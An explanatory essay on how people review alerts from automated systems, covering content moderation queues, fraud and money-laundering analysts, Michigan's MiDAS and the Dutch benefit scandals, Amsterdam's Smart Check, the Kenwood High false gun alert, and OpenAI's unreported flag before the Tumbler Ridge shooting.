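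The researchers recruited 240 people online, few of whom knew much about moderation. Each searched a collection of comments and chose at least ten words. Some saw the classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, while others wrote ordinary rules without its help. Half worked with Wikipedia comments, like those the classifier had learned from, and half with unfamiliar Reddit comments.

On Wikipedia, conditional delegation was more precise than the classifier alone or ordinary rules. The word "you" was a useful choice because the classifier could tell insults from harmless remarks that contained it. On Reddit, conditional delegation still improved on the classifier but did no better than ordinary rules. Showing people the words the classifier relied on most often made them faster, but on Reddit it also made their rules, as a set, less precise than ordinary ones. Many of them picked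 a common swear word from the list that Reddit users often write without meaning harm.

People can find some of the places where a classifier is reliable, but they can't make a poor classifier good, and explanations generated by the classifier may mislead them. The rules also left up every comment that contained none of the chosen words, however abusive, and the experiment measured little of what they missed.

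### What moderators look at besides the post

All these methods score each post separately, but moderators often consider more than the post itself. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 Reddit moderators who together looked after more than 400 subreddits. Over 84 per cent at least sometimes left the review queue to look for more context, even though newer versions of the queue show part of the conversation and the user's history.

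The moderators mostly wanted to read the surrounding conversation. One said that the thread would not change the decision to remove a comment that clearly broke a rule, but that it usually contained other people breaking the same rule. Another, whose advice gave the study its title, looked for clusters of reports, as a firefighter would look for several smoke alarms going off in one place. This moderator dealt with the whole thread before returning to single comments. A queue that scores each comment separately could scatter such a cluster among hundreds of unrelated cases.

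Reddit moderators disagreed about how much of a user's past behaviour it is fair to consider. One checked whether the author of a borderline joke had a history of trolling anywhere on Reddit. Another looked only at behaviour within the community and refused to punish people for what they did elsewhere. A classifier could use either kind of history, but someone has to choose which.

They also disagreed about which cases to review first. Just over half of those who used the queue worked through it in sequence at least some of the time. Some took the oldest cases first because that seemed fairer, or because AutoModerator had hidden a harmless post and its author was waiting. Others took the newest first because those conversations were still going on. Facebook's formula would treat most of these reasons as a matter of predicted views, but the delay matters to an author whose post has disappeared,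 even if few people would have read it.

AutoModerator hides posts before moderators see them, and moderators may never review them. The queue is the only place where they can systematically find and restore these posts. Nearly three quarters of the moderators had also unintentionally worked on the same case as a colleague, which wastes time they lack when there is a backlog. The researchers found the communities through people who had posted in forums about moderation and then invited each community's whole team, so the answers may come from unusually committed teams.

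Paid moderators have much less freedom to investigate. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) summarises Sarah Roberts's research on contractors who review hundreds of items a day for low wages, spend seconds on each and must memorise complicated rules that often change. Ruckenstein and Turunen (2020) argue in *Re-humanizing the Platform* that such systems make moderators behave like machines, choosing between keeping and deleting posts, when many would rather look after the conversation.

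Blackwell's own evidence comes from workshops in 2022 with 33 people who worked on or studied moderation. A data scientist at Twitter said people get the hardest cases because the algorithms can't settle them. Others said that review tools often leave out relevant context and that managers measure how long each decision takes. Moderators under that pressure learn to cut corners. Routing by uncertainty could make this worse by filling the queue with hard cases without allowing more time for each. In the earlier calculation, both the cost of a review and the error rate would rise, so fewer posts would be worth sending for review.

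It is also hard to say what counts as an error. One workshop participant found that about a third of annotators disagreed even about comments that a large dataset labelled as toxic. Another, a community moderator, described a word that is a serious insult to women in the United States but ordinary speech in Australia. More time would help a moderator find out where the speaker came from, but the moderator would still have to decide whose standard to apply.

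### When the moderators went home

In March 2020, the pandemic closed many of the offices where moderators worked. Many contractors could not review sensitive material from home, so Facebook and YouTube had far fewer moderators available. The companies' own figures for the following months are the closest thing to an experiment on what human review contributes.

YouTube chose to let its software remove more videos without human review. YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, up from about 6.1 million in the previous quarter. It said it had accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety so that it would miss fewer harmful videos. Appeals rose from about 166,000 to 325,000 and videos restored on appeal rose from about 41,000 to 160,000, so the share of appeals that succeeded doubled from about 25 to 50 per cent.

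This is good evidence that reviewers had been preventing wrongful removals, but it doesn't show how many. People appealed against fewer than 3 per cent of the removals, and those who did probably had better cases than those who didn't. YouTube had also deliberately lowered its standard of proof, so the figures reflect both the loss of reviewers and a decision to risk more wrongful removals in order to miss fewer violations.

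Facebook's results varied with the type of post. It acted on 22.5 million pieces of hate speech in the second quarter, up from 9.6 million in the first. The company attributed much of the rise to better detection and to automation in more languages. Makhijani and colleagues report 22.1 million for the third quarter, when some review work had resumed, which fits that explanation.

The number of posts about suicide and self-injury that the company acted on fell instead, from about 1.7 million to 0.9 million on Facebook and from about 1.3 million to fewer than 300,000 on Instagram. Facebook said it relied heavily on people for these decisions. On Instagram, the number returned to about 1.3 million in the third quarter, so it is unlikely that users had simply posted less of this material. Facebook's appeal figures for the spring are of little use because the company had too few reviewers to offer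 appeals consistently.

In the earlier calculation, a platform that loses its moderators has to pick a single point in the middle band, remove everything above it and leave up everything below. YouTube lowered that point for extremism and child safety and removed more harmless videos. Facebook and Instagram left up more posts about suicide and self-injury that a person would probably have acted on. People complained about the wrongly removed videos, but the posts Instagram missed came to light mainly because the company published its totals.

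Local events can also stop reviewers from working. A participant in Blackwell's workshops recalled a storm that cut power in the Philippines, where platforms had concentrated much of their outsourced review. None of the reviewers there could work.

### How much is automatic now?

TikTok removed about 189 million videos in the second quarter of 2025, according to its enforcement report. Software removed about 164 million of them, or 87 per cent, and TikTok later restored about 7.5 million of the total. The 87 per cent is a poor measure of how moderators spend their time because it covers only removals, and moderators may have looked at many more videos and left them up.

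Meta moved some decisions away from software in January 2025. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in the previous month might have been mistakes. Its software would now search mainly for illegal material and severe violations, and Meta would consider lesser violations only after a user reported them. The software would also need a higher confidence level to remove a post. Meta also said it had begun using language models to recheck some posts before removing them.

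Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 claimed that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. Over the same period, the share of Facebook views that went to bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent, and the share that went to violent and graphic posts rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Meta called these increases small and blamed the first partly on a surge of such posts in March. Both are small in absolute terms, but the share for violent and graphic posts grew by more than a third. Higher thresholds would be expected to produce both fewer wrongful removals and more violations left online, though one quarter isn't enough to separate the policy's effect from ordinary variation.

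The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a reason for each restriction and to record separately whether software found the post and whether software made the decision. A post that a classifier flagged and a moderator removed counts as automatic detection with a human decision, a distinction that many company reports blur. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) examined 353 million of these records, which eight large social media platforms submitted to an EU database in its first 100 days. They found that platforms filled in the fields in different ways, which makes the platforms harder to compare, and that some records, especially those from X, did not match the companies' own transparency reports.

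Even perfect records of this kind would cover only the posts that a platform restricted. To show whether it sends the right cases to people, a platform would also have to publish how often reviewers disagreed with the software, including on a random sample of posts that reviewers would not normally see. User satisfaction is a poor substitute. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, by Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts had just been removed. Only 18 per cent accepted that the removal was appropriate, and many of the others may well have broken a rule.

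## How does a fraud alert become an accusation?

A person wrongly found to have committed fraud can lose a bank account, a tax refund or part of their wages. The alert behind the finding usually shows only a mismatch, such as a payment that doesn't fit the customer's habits or two records of the same person's earnings that disagree. Someone then has to work out whether there is an innocent explanation. Checks on card payments, money laundering and welfare benefits differ greatly in how much of this work people do and whether the suspected person gets a chance to explain.

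### Card payments: a decision within minutes

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes fraud review at a large online retailer. Software scored each order from 0 to 1,000. It approved orders that scored below 500 (82.1 per cent of the total) and rejected those above 617 (3.2 per cent). Orders in between went to fraud analysts, along with some that the retailer's rules had flagged.

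The analyst sees the items, the billing and shipping addresses, the buyer's device and location, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve the order, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer to ask whether they are trying to buy the goods. An ordinary review takes about a minute, and the researchers allowed ten more minutes for an escalation.

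Nobody in this process has to accuse the customer. The cardholder is usually the victim of the fraud, so a phone call can settle the matter, and a customer whose order fails can try another card. The retailer finds out about many of the fraudulent orders it approved, because cardholders dispute charges they did not make. It learns less about the honest orders it rejected, because those customers have no charge to dispute.

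The researchers estimated what each mistake cost the retailer. Approving a fraudulent order cost three times its value, because the retailer lost the goods, paid a surcharge and risked attracting more fraud. Rejecting an honest order lost the sale half the time and carried a 10 per cent risk of losing a customer whose future orders were worth three times the present one. The expected cost was therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.8 times the order's value. If *p* is the probability of fraud, rejecting an order is cheaper than approving it when 3*p* > 0.8(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 0.21. The retailer should therefore reject some orders that are probably honest. The calculation includes the customer's inconvenience only if it costs the retailer money.

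### Do explanations help fraud analysts?

Suppliers often add an explanation to the score, typically a list of the facts that raised or lowered it most. Two experiments with the same three professional analysts tested whether this helps. The earlier experiment, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), used 1,300 real transactions from the range analysts normally review. The analysts judged 200 with only the transaction data, 200 with the score as well, and 300 with each of three common kinds of explanation added.

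Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions, with 500 transactions for each kind of display. This time 15 per cent of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the retailer's actual queue, compared with half in the first study. The analysts could now escalate a case, and the researchers measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose. They also added two sets of sham explanations, which listed random or plainly irrelevant facts.

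| What analysts saw | 2021: correct | 2021: seconds | 2022: correct | 2022: fraud caught | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 49% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 49% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Score and real explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 | 81–83% | 38–41% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 |
| Score and sham explanation | not tested | not tested | 81–83% | 30–39% | 9.0–9.7% | 56–62 |

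The score made analysts faster in both studies. In the 2021 study, it also made them less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover some of that loss, but the recovery was not statistically significant. In the 2022 study, the score improved accuracy, and explanations slowed analysts down without further improving accuracy. Real explanations did no better than sham ones.

The share of fraud probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Analysts who are used to a queue of mostly honest orders will tend to approve them, which looks bad when a researcher has made half of them fraudulent. Accuracy is also misleading in the realistic version, where approving every order would have been right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the real analysts under any condition. But if fraudulent and honest orders were of similar value, it would have lost about 13 per cent of possible revenue, compared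 with the 9 per cent or so that the analysts lost. (The researchers counted every escalated case as correctly decided, which flatters the analysts somewhat.)

Analysts in each study saw the data alone first, then the score, and the explanations last, so practice may partly explain why they worked faster with the score, but it can't explain why they slowed down again in 2022 when explanations appeared. One analyst said they stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another read and double-checked them. The share of fraud caught fell from 49 to about 39 per cent. This fall was not statistically significant, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline.

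The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27 to 36 per cent with real explanations. A bank that only asked its analysts whether the explanations helped would probably have kept the explanations.

### Which analyst should get the alert?

Analysts have different strengths, and each can handle only so many cases. Suppose a bank has 100 alerts about stolen identities and 100 about hijacked accounts, and two analysts who can each take 100. Ana correctly judges 95 per cent of the identity cases and 90 per cent of the hijacked accounts. Ben is weaker at both, correctly judging 90 per cent of the identity cases and 60 per cent of the hijacked accounts. If Ana takes the identity cases and Ben takes the hijacked accounts, they get 155 right. If they swap, they get 180 right, although Ana is then working on the cases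 she finds harder.

To choose which analyst should decide a case, and not just whether to defer to a person, software must learn how analysts differ. That requires many analysts' decisions on comparable cases, and no public dataset of this kind existed for fraud. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) therefore provides predictions by 50 synthetic analysts on synthetic applications for bank accounts. Each analyst has different biases and relies on particular facts to a different degree. The dataset also includes 300 test scenarios and limits on how many cases each analyst can take, so researchers can check whether an assignment method still works when the best analysts are busy. A method that works on FiFAR would still need a trial with real staff, because synthetic analysts have only the strengths and faults their designers gave them, while real staff get tired and get better at the cases they see most.

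### Money laundering: building a suspicion

When a bank looks for money laundering, it investigates its own customers, usually without a complaint from a victim. For *Banks as security actors*, Bosma (2022) observed this work for three months at a major Dutch bank and interviewed people elsewhere in the Netherlands and in Britain. The monitoring software usually runs at night, after the payments have gone through, and checks them against fixed rules and the behaviour the bank expects from that type of customer. Staff can raise alerts too, including those who serve customers at the counter, as Amicelle describes in *Financial crime and surveillance*.

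The analyst receives the customer's name, the rule that raised the alert and the transactions concerned. Bosma watched one analyst work through alerts about companies. The analyst opened the payment history and any earlier risk assessments, compared the directors in the bank's files with those in the public company register, and used Google Street View to check whether a business could plausibly operate at its stated address. The analyst also imagined being the customer and asked, "would it be logical for me to do it this way?" One account showed no fixed expenses, which the analyst recognised as part of a known laundering pattern.

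Several trails ended because the money had come from another bank, whose records the analyst could not see. The analysts in this department closed 75 per cent of alerts themselves, though Bosma warns that this proportion may not be typical even of this bank. For the rest, they had to question the customer through the staff who managed the customer relationship. If those staff saw nothing to worry about, the inquiry typically stopped there, so a colleague with a commercial interest in the customer could end it.

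The analyst finishes by writing an explanation, based on a few transactions, of why the customer's behaviour does or doesn't make sense. AI agents have also begun to write these explanations. A second person checks the explanation, and the file stays on the customer's record, where the next analyst who gets an alert about them sees the earlier findings. This saves work if the earlier behaviour had an innocent explanation, but it could also make a customer look more suspicious merely because someone reported them before.

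Canada's financial intelligence unit, FINTRAC, requires a report when there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" an offence, which it defines as a possibility that one has occurred. The bank doesn't have to verify the facts. *Suspicion-in-the-making* (Amicelle and Iafolla, 2018) examines how Canadian institutions arrive at such suspicions. In the University of Waterloo's summary of the study, *Bank customers’ financial activities being heavily policed*, Iafolla points out that reports of suspicious transactions, unlike the other kinds, have no minimum sum, and objects that the system does not allow proper consideration of "people's real-life experiences and contexts".

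A low standard is reasonable if the report is only a lead for the police to check. It is harder to defend when the bank acts on the same suspicion by closing the account. Dutch law forbids banks to tip off a customer whom they suspect of wrongdoing, so that customer may never get to answer the suspicion. Some customers still get to court. Bosma describes how ING tried in 2018 to drop AlFitra as a customer. AlFitra, a Salafist organisation in Utrecht, had received large amounts of cash from Kuwait without disclosing why. A court ruled that the bank first had to complete its own complaints procedure, but AlFitra later lost the account.

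### Why banks rarely learn whether they were right

The bank sends its reports to the national financial intelligence unit, which passes some of them on to the police. According to Europol figures that Bosma cites, only about 10 per cent of reports led to further investigation. An investigation can take years, and the bank seldom hears how it ended. In the Netherlands, the unit declares many reports suspicious purely because software has matched them with police records. In these cases, the bank's analyst may be the only person who has examined the transaction.

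More reports do not necessarily lead to more investigations. Lindsay reports in *Canada’s financial watchdog has more data on fishy transactions than ever* that institutions sent FINTRAC a record number of suspicious transaction reports in one year, at least 600,000, but disclosures to law enforcement did not rise.

Bosma puts the share of false positives at 90 to 95 per cent, in line with figures for the whole sector. But banks count an alert as false when an analyst clears it without opening a case or filing a report, and some of those alerts may have been correct. The bank found the other 5 to 10 per cent suspicious, but nobody has confirmed most of them, so the true share of correct alerts could be much lower.

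### The banks' case for automation

Banks have good reasons to want fewer alerts. Dutch banks employ thousands of people to check customers and transactions, and some analysts spend much of their time "clicking away false positives". *Transaction monitoring in anti-money laundering* (Oztas, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with eight specialists who work with the same kind of fixed rules, and it attributes high false positive rates and unnecessary cost to those rules. Banks can't simply raise their thresholds, because regulators may fine them for what they miss. One member of a monitoring team told Bosma that the bank preferred strict settings and that "you're drowning in the alerts" as a result.

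Terrorist financing is an extreme case. The sums are often small and come from legitimate income, so the payments look ordinary. One bank twice tried using its software supplier's rules for detecting it. The rules produced thousands of alerts but none that the team considered worth investigating, so the bank gave up on them.

Machine learning might do better, because a classifier can weigh many facts about a customer together instead of applying one rule at a time. In 2018, Bosma saw banks experimenting with such models, and by 2021 some were in full use. Training them is difficult because a bank has mostly its own analysts' decisions to use as data, whereas a retailer can use disputed charges. Training on analysts' decisions could save a great deal of routine work and make decisions more consistent, but the model would also copy the analysts' mistakes, and, as with moderators' decisions,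 those mistakes would not show in the records. Financial intelligence units could help by thoroughly investigating a random sample of reports and telling the banks what they found.

*Big data surveillance across fields* draws on fieldwork in a large North American bank. It concludes that bank monitoring amounts to everyday mass surveillance, but falls far short of both its crime-fighting goals and dystopian fears about big data.

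### Michigan: when silence counted as fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which could take a case from the first flag to the seizure of wages. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), set out the steps:

1. The software found a discrepancy between what a claimant and an employer had reported.
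2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper.
3. If no reply came, it found that the claimant had committed fraud intentionally. It did the same if the claimant ticked certain answers, even if they also stated that they had not meant to give false information.
4. It demanded the money back, with a penalty of two to four times the amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, it intercepted their tax refunds. The agency could then take part of their wages.

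MiDAS created some of the discrepancies by averaging a claimant's income instead of looking at individual pay cheques, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaged over the quarter, that is about $462 a week, so the claimant appears to have been earning while unemployed.

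Claimants had little chance to clear this up. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in an earlier opinion that the questionnaire did not include the reason the software had flagged them. MiDAS also searched six years of past claims, so some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used, and others never went out. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff, did not answer one that arrived after her benefits had ended. A year later, the agency demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted in court that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left its letters unread, which was careless but hardly evidence that she had lied about why she left her job.

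Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that the state had found 93 per cent of those it had re-examined so far to be wrong. The often-quoted 93 per cent covers only the roughly 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, according to the Associated Press (2017). Michigan's Talent Investment Agency gave the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85 per cent of 40,195 findings made by computer alone, and 44 per cent of 22,589 findings in cases that the computer had opened and then referred to an investigator. In total, it reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings.

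The difference between 85 and 44 per cent suggests that investigators prevented some errors, but it doesn't measure how many, because the software did not refer cases at random. Investigators may have received clearer or more difficult ones. Even so, 44 per cent is a very high error rate for cases that a person had supposedly checked.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so many of the original flags were correct about the overpayment. The error was to infer intent from the overpayment, and better detection of discrepancies would not have corrected it. The court found that MiDAS had no programming that could establish intent.

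### What the human reviewers could do

Staff could also decide MiDAS cases, but they used the same "logic trees" as the software. These fixed rules treated silence as fraud, so a person who followed them would reach the same result. Sometimes it was unclear whether a person had been involved at all. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided one plaintiff's case, but the file showed the word "batch", which marked automatic changes, beside steps that occurred within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

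The consulting firm CSG, which helped manage the project, had advised the agency to let the software recommend decisions and have an examiner review them. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. The screeners in Allegheny County sometimes worked under a similar rule and still overrode wrong scores, but they had their own information about the family. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought such a finding was too harsh on claimants, though in hindsight that reluctance looks like a useful safeguard.

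Appeals did not make up for the missing review. The backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to an audit by the state's Auditor General (FOX 17, 2016). Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules without success. The director switched off automatic fraud decisions around August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a later ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The federal Labor Department then told the agency that an automated system may not make fraud findings. Litigation over who was responsible continued for years, and the Sixth Circuit issued a further appeal ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

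Michigan now requires a person to verify a finding of fraud. The state has also begun to use AI on applications for food aid. Michele Gilman, a law professor, told Route Fifty that reviewers need to know the limits of such systems to avoid deferring to them too much. The MiDAS files suggest that reviewers also need permission to depart from the software's rules and a way to hear from the claimant.

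### The Netherlands: a flag without a reason

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used a classifier from 2013 to score applications by their risk of error or fraud, and an official reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official was not told why the classifier had scored a file as high risk. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

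A camera operator who receives a puzzling alert can look at the picture and see a puddle, but an official with an unexplained risk score could only search the whole file for something wrong, knowing that the software had flagged it as suspicious. Many applications contain some small mistake, such as a missing signature. If the official found one, it would seem to confirm the score, even if the score had been based on something else, such as nationality.

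Under the administration's reading of the law, parents who could not account for even a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the benefit for the whole year, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. Officials frequently could not or would not tell them what they had done wrong. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The classifier was only one cause of this. Many of the parents came under suspicion without any risk score, because investigators had targeted their childcare agency. Officials applied the same harsh rules to them. A reason beside each score might have exposed the use of nationality sooner, and it would have shown officials what to check. But it would not have stopped them from reclaiming a year's benefit over a missing signature. The experiments with fraud analysts also suggest that explanations alone may not improve decisions.

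### Amsterdam tests a fairer model and stops

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a classifier meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each fact adds to the score. A high score led to an investigation by a person, with no automatic penalty.

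Although the model did not use nationality, in tests it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, presumably because other facts were correlated with nationality. The developers largely removed the difference by giving some past cases more weight in training.

The city then ran a three-month pilot on real applications in 2023. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam ended the project that November.

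Smart Check provided the explanations that Dutch tax officials had lacked and left the decision to a person, a step MiDAS had often bypassed, but it still wasn't good enough at choosing whom to investigate. The city found this out in three months because it compared the model with its own caseworkers and checked the errors for each group. Michigan made tens of thousands of fraud findings before it re-examined them.

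## What goes wrong when an alert passes between several people?

Checking an alert correctly prevents harm only if everyone who might act on it learns the result. Many of Michigan's false fraud findings went out without a proper review, but at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, three people reviewed a false gun alert and cancelled it within two minutes. Armed police still arrived 17 minutes later because someone else had passed on the original alert without noticing the cancellation.

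### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Omnilert, an American company, sells software that searches camera images for guns. Baltimore County's schools introduced it in 2023. On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were waiting for a lift home after football practice, and one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), issued jointly with the county police, gives the official timeline. The Baltimore Banner reported what Omnilert's staff did, which the official account leaves out.

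| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's software and monitoring team | The software flagged an object, and the company's reviewers decided that it looked like a gun and sent the image to the school system |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a school-safety facilitator from the county police | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | Kenwood's principal | Reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct |
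| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon.

Only the school system's Department of School Safety had the authority to verify an alert. Its staff notified the police if they validated the alert, and if they cancelled it, nobody was supposed to do anything more. Principals and other staff received both alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". That was a lot to expect of a principal, who would learn that someone at the school might have a gun and then had to leave the matter to other people. The rule was also easy to get wrong. A spokesperson for the school system first told the Banner that the principal had followed protocol by contacting the resource officer, then clarified later that week that principals should deal directly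 with the central security office.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the incident and found that 15 people had received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. According to the report, someone zooming in on a phone screen could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal also tried to reach safety staff, but did not notice the cancellation until after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

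### The inspector general on bias and training

The inspector general had received complaints that the software targeted students of colour, but found no bias, on the grounds that the software analyses objects and movement, not a person's race or gender. The inspector general also concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand had caused the alert, not the bag itself. Omnilert had blamed the lighting and the bag's colouring as well as the way he held it.

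This finding is weaker than it sounds, because software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for instance if it reads images of darker skin less well. Amsterdam's welfare model did not use nationality either, but in tests it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often. The school system has sent its staff thousands of alerts since 2023, so an investigator could sample the false ones and compare how often they involved students of each group. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students, which no test of the software could answer.

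The school system said principals had received in-person instruction before Omnilert went live, but the inspector general could not confirm this because there were no attendance logs. Staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had received no individual training. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also found that the school system loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

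### How a possible gun became a person with a weapon

Fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts Omnilert had sent to Baltimore County's staff required a call to the police. If staff generally judged those alerts correctly, any one alert had less than a one in 100 chance of showing a real threat before anyone at the school system had looked at it. The chance was even lower for the Kenwood alert after three people had cancelled it, but the officers who drove to Kenwood had a report of a person with a weapon.

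The official timeline does not record the wording of the calls, but this could have happened without anyone exaggerating. People shorten a message when they repeat it, and words such as "possible" are easy to drop because the sentence still makes sense without them. The message also gained authority as it was passed on, because a precinct has good reason to take a call from one of its own officers more seriously than an alert from a camera system. But neither the principal nor the resource officer is reported to have seen a gun, so the call was based on the same image that the safety staff had already rejected.

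According to the students' lawyers, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert. If so, the format made matters worse, because a screenshot doesn't show any later changes to the alert.

At Kenwood, the cancellation went out 11 minutes before the principal called the resource officer, in time to prevent the call. But it was one more text message and required no action, whereas the alert came with a picture of a student apparently holding a gun, which any principal would want to examine closely. The cancellation could also go only to people on the original list. Once the principal and the resource officer began telling others, the system had no way to notify those people that the alert was no longer active.

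Another weakness of a long chain is that each person may rely on someone else's check. Omnilert defends forwarding anything that could be a firearm by saying that trained people will review it, which gives its own reviewers little reason to stop a doubtful image. The police said afterwards that their officers had responded appropriately "based on the information provided at the time". Yet WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes several officers looking at the picture together and concluding, after they had already searched Allen, that it looked more like a bag than a weapon.

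Extra reviewers may not help if they rely on each other to catch mistakes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a careful reviewer catches 90 per cent of false alerts. Two such reviewers working independently would miss only 1 per cent. But if each relies on the other and catches only 60 per cent, together they would miss 40 per cent of 40 per cent, or 16 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for one careful reviewer alone. Real reviewers would also tend to make the same mistakes, because an image that looks like a gun to one person will probably look like a gun to the next.

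The principal made a different kind of mistake. As far as the inspector general's account shows, the principal acted because they did not know anyone had checked.

### When a warning stops inside a company

The opposite error occurred at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a school, before committing suicide. OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse had flagged the attacker's account about eight months earlier, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

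The alert's category was "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. The user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days in June 2025. Israel National News, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that employees debated whether this indicated a real threat and that some urged the company to tell the Canadian authorities. The company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but told the police about it only after the shooting. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports the police's confirmation of this.

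OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer users to the police if they posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) quotes the company as saying it found no credible or imminent planning. That may have been a fair reading of the rule, since the attack was eight months away. The word "imminent" excludes someone who is dangerous but not yet ready to act, even if their messages are worrying. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police. DW reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

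Uncertainty was lost here too, but in the other direction. Some employees thought the user might be a real danger, and others evidently disagreed. The rule allowed only a referral or no referral, so the police did not hear that some staff were worried. The ban also meant OpenAI would see no further warning signs from that account.

The local police had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, but OpenAI didn't have this information. Combining what the police and OpenAI knew might matter. Suppose that one in 10,000 users flagged for violent messages later attacks someone, and that a police record of removed firearms is 50 times as common among those who do as among those who don't. A flagged user with such a record would then have about a one in 200 chance of attacking someone. That risk might justify a conversation, but would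 hardly justify sending armed officers.

These numbers, which are also made up, illustrate the case against referring everyone. Out of 10,000 flagged users, 9,999 would never have attacked anybody, and each referral could send police to the home of someone who had been writing a crime novel. If the police treated such referrals as Baltimore County's officers treated the call from Kenwood, some of those visits would be dangerous. A referral also might not have prevented the shooting, since the police already knew about the person and had once taken guns away. A company could reduce the harm of a lower threshold by stating how uncertain it is and asking the police to check their own records before visiting anyone.

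At OpenAI, a few leaders could stop a warning from going any further, which protects users from false accusations but also blocks correct warnings. Baltimore County's schools had nearly the opposite arrangement. A few people could cancel an alert, but many others had the information and the means to call the police.

### Who gets the blame

After such failures, the person nearest to the failure often takes the blame despite having had limited control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. In the 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and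 paid less attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice in flying by hand and then returned control to them during an emergency.

Parts of the response to Kenwood follow this pattern. In a statement carried by ABC 17 News, Omnilert expressed regret but maintained that "the process functioned as intended". Myriam Rogers, the school superintendent, said the program had done what it was supposed to do by raising an alert for humans to check. The school system then promised to remind and retrain staff to follow the existing protocols. If the software worked and the protocols were sound, the obvious remaining explanation is that the principal made a mistake.

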